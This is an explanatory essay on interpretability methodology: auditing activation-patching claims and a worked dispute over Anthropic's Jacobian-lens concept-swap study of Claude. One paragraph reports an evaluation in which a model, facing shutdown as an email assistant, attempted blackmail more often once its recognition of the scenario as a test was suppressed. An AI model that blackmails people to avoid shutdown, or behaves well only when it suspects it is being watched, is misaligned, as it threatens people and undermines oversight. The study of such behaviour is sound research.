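A threshold fixed in advance, like a recorded prediction, is useful only if a wrong explanation could miss it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, gives an unusually frank example. McCann, an independent researcher, explained a small transformer that checks nested brackets and set four thresholds in advance:

1. The explanation's outputs must be almost identical to the model's.
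2. Its weights must be almost identical to the model's.
3. Its predictions of the effects of patches must correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
4. Its predictions of the damage from removing components must meet the same standard.

The explanation narrowly failed the test on outputs, with an error 1.74 times the permitted level. It passed all the other tests, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed them. The explanation was an annotated version of the trained model, so the weights had to match. The predictions came from a formula that must add up to the measured effect, apart from rounding, so the correlations had to be nearly perfect whatever the annotations were.

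When McCann used the same explanation to predict effects in separately trained copies of the network, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. The explanation could have passed these tests, but it failed. McCann suggests it failed because each copy stores similar information in different internal coordinates. The comparison with new networks led to this hypothesis, while the near-perfect correlations within one network provided no information about the mechanism.

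### Stating assumptions and auditing claims

A reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing what it assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, published in May, propose that any interpretability paper that makes such a claim should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is meant to establish it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
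4. Test at least one assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

They list three typical assumptions of activation patching: the patched components account for every causal route to the answer, the patch does not activate a normally dormant route, and the metric measures the behaviour in question. The second assumption appears to be false for Makelov and colleagues' patch in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. If a paper had stated that assumption, readers would have known what to check.

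Lin and Liu also audited ten prominent papers and found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three had a partial check. Lin and Liu then asked two people to classify 30 papers, and they also recorded no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim.

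The larger audit is weak evidence about dedicated sections. Its two raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would probably have missed such a section, which made the result likely whatever the papers contained. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. The audit of ten papers covered the main text through a search, but only one person classified the papers, and Lin and Liu had chosen them deliberately. As they acknowledge, their argument for disclosure does not depend on these figures.

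In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose that the field develop shared standards for auditing experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

Their example is a ten-step checklist for activation patching. The auditor defines the behaviour and hypotheses, collects the code, prompts and random seeds, and checks that the prompts are suitable. The next steps cover the corrupted prompts, the metric, the patch sites and the unpatched baselines. The auditor then reproduces some of the results, repeats them with other settings, and reviews the interpretation.

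Lan and colleagues illustrate the checklist with an imagined medical study. A model labels descriptions of symptoms as urgent or not, and the researchers claim to have found the components responsible. Their results reproduce, but they measured only the probability of "urgent". When auditors compare "urgent" with "not urgent", they find that several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect. For example, a patch might raise "urgent" from 0.2 to 0.3 and "not urgent" from 0.4 to 0.6 by taking probability from other words. "Not urgent" would still be twice as likely as "urgent", so the patch wouldn't have changed the model's preference between the two labels.

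However, a guaranteed result would score well on most of this checklist. The embedding patch reproduces every time, with any metric, prompt or random seed. Only the review of the interpretation might catch the problem. The null baselines that Lan and colleagues recommend elsewhere in their proposal would identify it. An auditor should also work out whether the patch could have failed before trying to reproduce it.

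### Costs, and the case for exempting exploratory work

Some of these tests take little computation. Checking whether a patch is a cut requires no computation on the model. Building a random network requires no training, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some baselines need at most one extra run. Repeating the map of 180 patches in GPT-2 small on 20 random networks would take another 3,600 patches per prompt, which is not much computation for a model of that size.

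Testing a circuit search takes more compute because the researcher must repeat the whole search. Mahale planned 1,540 searches. Geng and colleagues ran 1,680 and allowed 30 minutes for each, or up to 840 hours. For a very large model, even 20 random copies may be too many, so a researcher might randomise a single layer instead. People outside the company that owns a model often can't run any of these tests because they have no access to its activations.

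Researchers who are still looking for hypotheses have good reason to skip most of the tests. At that stage, a false lead wastes only a follow-up experiment, while a strict standard could make researchers discard a real effect before anyone understands it. Useful discoveries are also hard to plan. Wang and colleagues had not been looking for the backup heads, and might have left them out if they could report only hypotheses registered in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

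Lan and colleagues also consider the objection that standards would be premature in such a young field and might discourage new methods. They agree that the field was right to begin with free exploration, and they want minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section on assumptions could become boilerplate. A careless reviewer would accept a list of standard assumptions copied from another paper.

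Researchers could abuse the exemption by calling a paper exploratory while announcing a mechanism in its abstract, so it is better to apply the rules to individual claims than to whole papers. "These results suggest looking at layers 7 and 8" needs little support, while "these four heads carry the position of the repeated name" needs tests that it could have failed. A researcher can explore on one set of prompts, write down the resulting claim, and test it on another. Even exploratory work should include the check for guaranteed results, because a patch that had to succeed doesn't help researchers decide where to look next.

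### Checking a new patching claim

The following steps put the cheapest checks first, so that a reader can often stop early.

1. Write the claim in one sentence. Decide whether it says that the answer depends on something, where the network keeps some information, or what the network computes.
2. List at least two other mechanisms that would give the same answers to the same prompts. If the claim is true of all of them, it is a restatement.
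3. Trace the paths from the changed tokens to the output. If the patch blocks them all, full recovery was guaranteed, and the result supports only the patching code.
4. Estimate how probable the result is under the claim and under each rival. If the probabilities are similar, look for a patch on which the mechanisms disagree, preferably one that predicts an answer neither prompt gives.
5. Find out how many sites, metrics and prompts the researchers tried, and whether they fixed the claim and the pass mark before the final test.
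6. Check the size of the effect. Look at the scores of both answers separately, patch in both directions, and repeat the experiment with a different corrupted prompt.
7. Compare the score with null baselines. Use random or partly trained networks for a claim about what the model learned, and random sites for a claim about location.
8. If the claim is about a circuit, compare it with the full model prompt by prompt, run the model without it, and remove its connections one at a time. Use more than one kind of replacement value.
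9. Search for a different circuit of the same size that scores as well. If there is one, find a patch that separates the two, or report both.
10. Repeat the analysis with other defensible settings and on prompts unlike the original ones. Keep only the parts of the claim that stay the same, and list the rivals that remain.

A claim that fails at step 8 or 9 may still be true in a weaker form. For instance, if two circuits both pass and share three heads, the evidence may support a claim about those heads even though it can't show which circuit is right.

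## A dispute worked through: swapping concepts inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic edited single concepts inside Claude, the company's language model, as it worked out an answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". When the researchers swapped the internal vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the top answer became "6". Neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

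Gurnee and colleagues see this as part of a larger finding. According to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, the brain does most of its processing in separate unconscious systems, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. The researchers argue that language models have developed something that does a similar job to this workspace, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

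Readers have objected that such an edit may only push the model to say a word, that researchers already knew models work this way, and that the theory of consciousness behind the paper is trivial. These objections need separate answers.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues start from the words that the model could say. For every word in its vocabulary, their Jacobian lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later in the text. They compute these directions separately for each layer:

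1. Take the residual stream at one position and calculate how a tiny change in it would alter the residual stream after the last layer, at that position and at later ones. The result is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and a thousand prompts that resemble training text. This gives one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. Multiply J by W, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final residual stream into logits. Each row of the product is the vector for one word.

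To read an activation h, they rank the whole vocabulary by these scores:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes activations have the same format in every layer. The two methods mostly agree near the output, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results earlier in the network, although its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

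The averaging matters for the dispute because, on the spider prompt alone, a push towards "spider" might also raise the score for "8", since the model is about to use "spider" to find "8". Averaging over a thousand other prompts should remove most of that connection. The method also gives the researchers less freedom than DAS does, because nobody trained the "ant" vector to make the model answer "6".

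Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as every activation that is a sum of a small number of these vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer they tested. Only single-token words have vectors, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name.

### What the swaps changed

A swap exchanges two amounts and leaves everything else alone. Suppose an activation contains 4 units of the "spider" vector and none of the "ant" vector. After the swap, it contains 4 units of "ant" and none of "spider". In general, if V is a matrix with the two vectors as its columns, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c = V⁺h gives the two amounts, the new activation is:

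patched = h + V × (c with its entries exchanged − c)

The researchers apply the swap at every token position, across a band of layers. It changes only two dimensions of the residual stream, so it does not cut later layers off from the prompt. The words "spins webs" are still there, and later layers can still use everything else the model has computed from them. The set-up therefore did not guarantee that the answer would be "6".

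Similar effects appeared in other tasks. When Claude continues a poem after the line "The soldier marched into the night", it plans to end the next line with "fight" and writes "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" with "light" produced "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the planned rhyme. In another task, the model is given a list of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told whether the last outcome made it happy or sad. Vectors for repeating the last choice were strong after a happy outcome, and vectors for switching were strong after a sad one. Exchanging them flipped the model's choice in both cases.

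Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps work on 50 factual prompts that require one unspoken step. They chose the replacement concept at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top answer. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

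Another experiment tested whether several computations use the same vector. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Anthropic's summary of the research uses this example, but the swap was less reliable in the full set of tests. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept's vector was already weak.

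Unlike the prompt about spiders, these prompts name the original concept, as in "the capital of France is". Premise 2 of the criticism is therefore more plausible here, since replacing "France" at every position resembles typing "China". A 40% success rate shows that the two aren't equivalent, but this experiment is still better evidence that different computations share a vector than that the model infers unspoken steps.

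Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation. They estimated a concept's vector without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the concept, then split the vector into a J-space part and a remainder. In the reporting task, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the reasoning task, it had to answer a question with an unspoken step.

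| What the swap exchanges | Reporting: new item among top five answers | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the estimated vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The reporting results are close to what we should expect, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. They acknowledge that this creates some connection to verbal report "by construction". The reasoning results are more informative because the correct new answer is a different word from the concept they swapped in. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the estimated vector's variance, yet it changed the answer more than twice as often as the remainder.

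### Whether a swap only pushes the model to say a word

If the "ant" vector only pushed the model to say "ant", the model should have answered the spider prompt with "ant". It answered "6", so the vector did more than that in this experiment. General disruption also doesn't explain most of the successes well. A damaged model might answer "6" by luck, since few leg counts are plausible, but it would rarely name the right capital for a randomly chosen country.

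The objection is stronger when a model writes a long response, because each word it writes can influence the rest. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses this in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was acting as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In its reasoning, the model called the scenario a test in 71% of responses, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the model called the scenario a test in 3% of responses and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

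The edit may have removed the model's suspicion, or it may only have stopped the model from writing the words that would have reminded it to behave well. Nanda expects that deleting those words from the output vocabulary would also reduce how often the model mentions a test. That control would show how much of the change in behaviour comes from the missing words.

He still thinks the edit had some effect beyond them, since the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the about 52 responses that didn't mention a test. If omitting those words led to blackmail 7% of the time, as in the edited model, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent responses would be about 2%. But the responses came from only six prompts, so they may not have been independent.

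### Whether swapping France is the same as swapping Paris

A subtler objection applies even when the answer is a different word from the swapped concept. Suppose the model is completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", and a swap replaces the vector for France with the vector for China. If the vectors for France and Paris point in similar directions, removing France also removes some of Paris. The answer could then change even if the model doesn't use the country to look up its capital.

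For example, suppose all the vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity is 0.5 between France and Paris and between China and Beijing, and the two pairs are orthogonal to each other. An activation with only 4 units of France already scores 2 for Paris and 0 for Beijing. Swapping France with China changes these scores to 0 and 2, which favours Beijing. But swapping Paris with Beijing in the original activation also gives 0 and 2.

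Nanda describes a related possibility. The model might represent a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, the fact that the prompt asks for a capital city. Adding the two could give Paris directly, without the model first identifying the country and then looking up its capital.

Comparing the two kinds of swap at different layers can test both explanations. If France matters only because it resembles Paris, or because both express Frenchness, then swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country, and at about the same layers. If the model identifies the country first, some layers should represent France but not yet Paris. Swapping the country at those layers should work, while swapping the answer should have little effect.

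In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda reads the same comparison as showing that swapping the intermediate is also considerably more effective in the layers that probably lie between the two steps. He concludes that neither explanation fits. The comparison is the most useful control in the paper because an account based on two steps and one based on similar vectors predict different results.

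The comparison uses only successful trials, so it can't explain why the swap failed on 30% of prompts. If "successful" means that swapping the intermediate worked, this selection also biases the comparison of the two swaps' strength in the intermediate's favour, though it should affect the comparison of their depth less.

A late effect could also mean that the lens has a poor vector for the answer at earlier layers. The answer might then already be present at layers where swapping it fails. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this kind of mismatch as one reason why swaps of number words worked poorly, and the answers here, "6" and "8", are numbers.

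An arithmetic experiment makes the mismatch less likely as a general explanation. Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last position, the intermediate value 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, then 42 about eight layers later (on a scale of 100), and 49 only in the final layers. Nanda points out that patching with vectors estimated from average activations, without the lens, gave the same order. A mismatch between the lens and the model's number vectors would not explain that agreement.

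The poetry result is harder to judge. Nanda finds it compelling because the model seems to select the rhyme first and then compute the word before it. But "light" and "morning" are related, so their vectors may overlap, and the swap could have directly raised the probability of "morning". Swapping "coming" with "morning" at different layers would help test this.

### Tasks that the swap leaves unchanged

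If a swap were equivalent to changing the prompt, it should affect every task that depends on the changed information. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

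They found this pattern across eight passages, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. They conclude that only some computations use the J-space. However, they applied the swap only to the tokens of the question and left the passage unedited. The difference between the tasks is real, but it could arise because the model continues in Spanish by attending to the passage and uses the question tokens for the other tasks.

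A second experiment avoids this problem because it applies the swap at every position. Language models track the length of lines of text so they can break new lines in the right place. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the length of a line, it answered 46. When they asked for the number's first letter, it answered "F", for "forty-six". They then mapped the vectors for numbers in the forties to those for numbers in the sixties. The answers changed to 65 and "S", but the model still broke its lines in the same place when continuing the text.

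The changed letter is good evidence that later computations use the number, since in that task the model never had to write it. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence. Number words barely appeared in the lens when the model was only continuing the text, so the swap exchanged amounts already close to zero and could hardly have had an effect, whatever mechanism breaks the lines. The informative result is that the model can use a line's length while number words barely appear in the lens, and that they do appear when a question calls for them.

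### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic sent Nanda a draft of the paper to review. He identifies four claims in it. He accepts that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate variables and that the Jacobian lens is a good way to access it. He is somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful for auditing models, and offers no strong opinion on whether the space resembles a global workspace. He also says that he needed less evidence than a sceptic would because he already suspected such a space existed.

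With two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They built the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and had to write new test questions suited to the model. For comparison, they tried the logit lens, the Chinese word for each intermediate concept, and the answer itself.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
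|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations between words | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Naming an item the model has thought of | Weak but positive effect of swaps |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer did better than swapping the intermediate |
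| Poetry | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

For multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate changed the answers. This looked like a modest success until the team compared it with swapping the answer. Without that baseline, they might have reported an effect that similar vectors would produce anyway.

Nanda suggests that the facts Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. That is plausible, and in some of the prompts he examined the two swaps worked about equally well. But he proposed this after seeing the result, while the explanation that the vectors merely overlap predicted it beforehand. Suppose swapping the answer would work better with probability 0.9 if the vectors merely overlap, and 0.3 if Qwen takes two steps but the test facts are too easy. The result then favours overlap in Qwen by 3 to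 1.

A follow-up could test his explanation by measuring beforehand how similar each intermediate is to its answer. If he is right, swapping the intermediate should work better on the pairs with low similarity. If it still does worse on those pairs, the case for two separate steps in Qwen would be much weaker.

The pattern of successes is also a problem for the paper, because the poetry and arithmetic results in Claude, which Nanda calls particularly convincing, did not replicate. The multilingual results did, but he finds them only mildly interesting because English and Chinese words for the same thing probably have similar vectors. He attributes the failures to possible mistakes by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. Either could be true, and the team did build its test questions quickly. But he also counted the low scores for word associations as a success after he inspected individual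 examples and noted that the test accepted only one correct answer. If low scores can count as successes and failures count as problems with the test, the replication can't provide much evidence against the original claim.

His team's work does support the narrower claim that the method transfers to another model. The lens gave meaningful results in Qwen, and Nanda says he can't explain the successful experiments as changes to the predicted next word. The replication doesn't settle whether Qwen solves multi-step questions the way Claude appears to. It also doesn't bear directly on the comparison in Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate took effect earlier.

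### What researchers already knew

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked Nanda what it had shown that wasn't already known. The reader said that the J-space isn't really a separate space, and that earlier work on steering had already found directions with a consistent meaning across contexts. Nanda himself argues in his review that something like the J-space must exist.

Nanda replied that scattered examples and intuition are very different from a detailed study. He said he could have been wrong, or the space could have taken another form. For instance, a model might have represented the same concept in different directions in different contexts. He also said the notable concepts are those that belong to neither the input nor the output, such as intermediate values in a calculation.

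The reader is partly right. If a model works in steps across its layers, the intermediate values have to pass through the residual stream, so finding them there is expected. The vectors that make up the J-space can also span the entire residual stream, so the J-space isn't a separate region of it. Its distinguishing feature is that only a few of these vectors are strongly active at a time.

Even the central experiment, the spider result, was a new example of an effect that researchers had already observed. Gurnee and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to find the unspoken concept in a two-step question and then changed the answer by patching along that concept's direction.

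But the architecture doesn't determine how a model stores its intermediate values. A model could have used a different direction for France in every kind of question, or directions unrelated to the word "France". Nanda says it is surprising that a method based on the model's output words finds these values at all. Earlier work also did not establish that a part with 10–15% of an estimated vector's variance would account for most of the vector's effect on reasoning.

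Nanda therefore has the stronger case that the study provides evidence, because an expected result can still distinguish between hypotheses. The reader reasonably objects to the claim of novelty and to calling this a new space. Someone who doubted that models reuse the same vector for different questions had more to learn from the study than Nanda did, although the test of reuse succeeded in only 40% of trials at normal strength.

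### Hoel's charge of triviality

Erik Hoel, who studies theories of consciousness, made a different criticism in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that a theory of consciousness based only on what a system can report is trivial. Scientists usually judge what people are conscious of by what they report. If a theory defines consciousness as the information available for report, its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source, so they can never disagree. Hoel calls this "strict dependency".

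He thinks the paper comes close to this because the Jacobian lens measures how activations influence the model's words. As support, he notes that the logit lens, which measures even more directly what the model is ready to say, finds much of the same structure.

The charge is sound against anyone who treats an activation in the J-space as conscious just because the model can report it. Gurnee and colleagues don't go that far, since they distinguish access to information from subjective experience and say they study only access. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain's global workspace, go further in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They equate entry into the workspace with being conscious of something. They also observe that Gurnee and colleagues built the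 J-space specifically to capture what a model can report.

Dehaene and Naccache can reply that their theory makes other predictions. In people, they say, neural activity rises suddenly about a quarter of a second after a stimulus when the person becomes aware of it, and this could have turned out otherwise. Hoel's objection therefore works best against a simplified version of the theory. It is less clear whether the same test works in a language model.

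Gurnee and colleagues tried something similar with Sonnet 4.5. They blended the embeddings of two country names in different proportions and measured how close the resulting activation was to the activation for each country alone. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions fairly closely. From about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped from one country to the other at a threshold. The measure has to be 0 for one pure country and 1 for the other, so only the shape of the curve between them is informative. The jump is also compatible with Hoel's simpler explanation, that the model has settled on an interpretation of an ambiguous word, so it is weak evidence for a workspace specifically.

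Hoel's argument has much less force against the claim about mechanism. He asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. This would happen in a network that reports a concept from one copy and reasons with another. Suppose two networks work out "spider" and copy it to a direction that lets them name the animal when asked. The first also uses this copy to find the number of legs, while the second uses a separate copy that it can't report. Both networks say "spider" and answer "8". If researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the reportable copy, the first network answers "6" and the second still answers "8".

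The swap in Claude could therefore have failed, even though the researchers chose the vectors for their connection to speech. Its success is evidence about an intermediate variable. A circuit explanation also needs the components that compute "spider" and those that use it to find "8", which Gurnee and colleagues don't identify. Nanda makes the same distinction when he says the lens finds variables, not algorithms.

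Hoel calls the paper an interesting study of what models can report and accepts that reportability may be useful for multi-step reasoning. He mainly objects to using those findings to suggest that models have almost everything consciousness requires.

Hoel also questions the claim that models have a workspace with clear boundaries. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens vectors form three blocks of similar layers, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as processing the input, the workspace and preparing the output. They concede that their judgment about where the workspace ends was "somewhat post-hoc", that the blocks are less distinct in some models, and that testing only a sample of layers made the blocks look sharper than they are. Hoel cites someone else's preliminary analysis, which found no such three-part structure in open models. Nanda's team saw less clean blocks in Qwen, and the middle one seemed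 to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

These results are evidence against the claim that language models in general have a sharply bounded workspace. They have little bearing on the spider experiment, because a model can use an intermediate concept in its middle layers even if those layers have no clear boundary.
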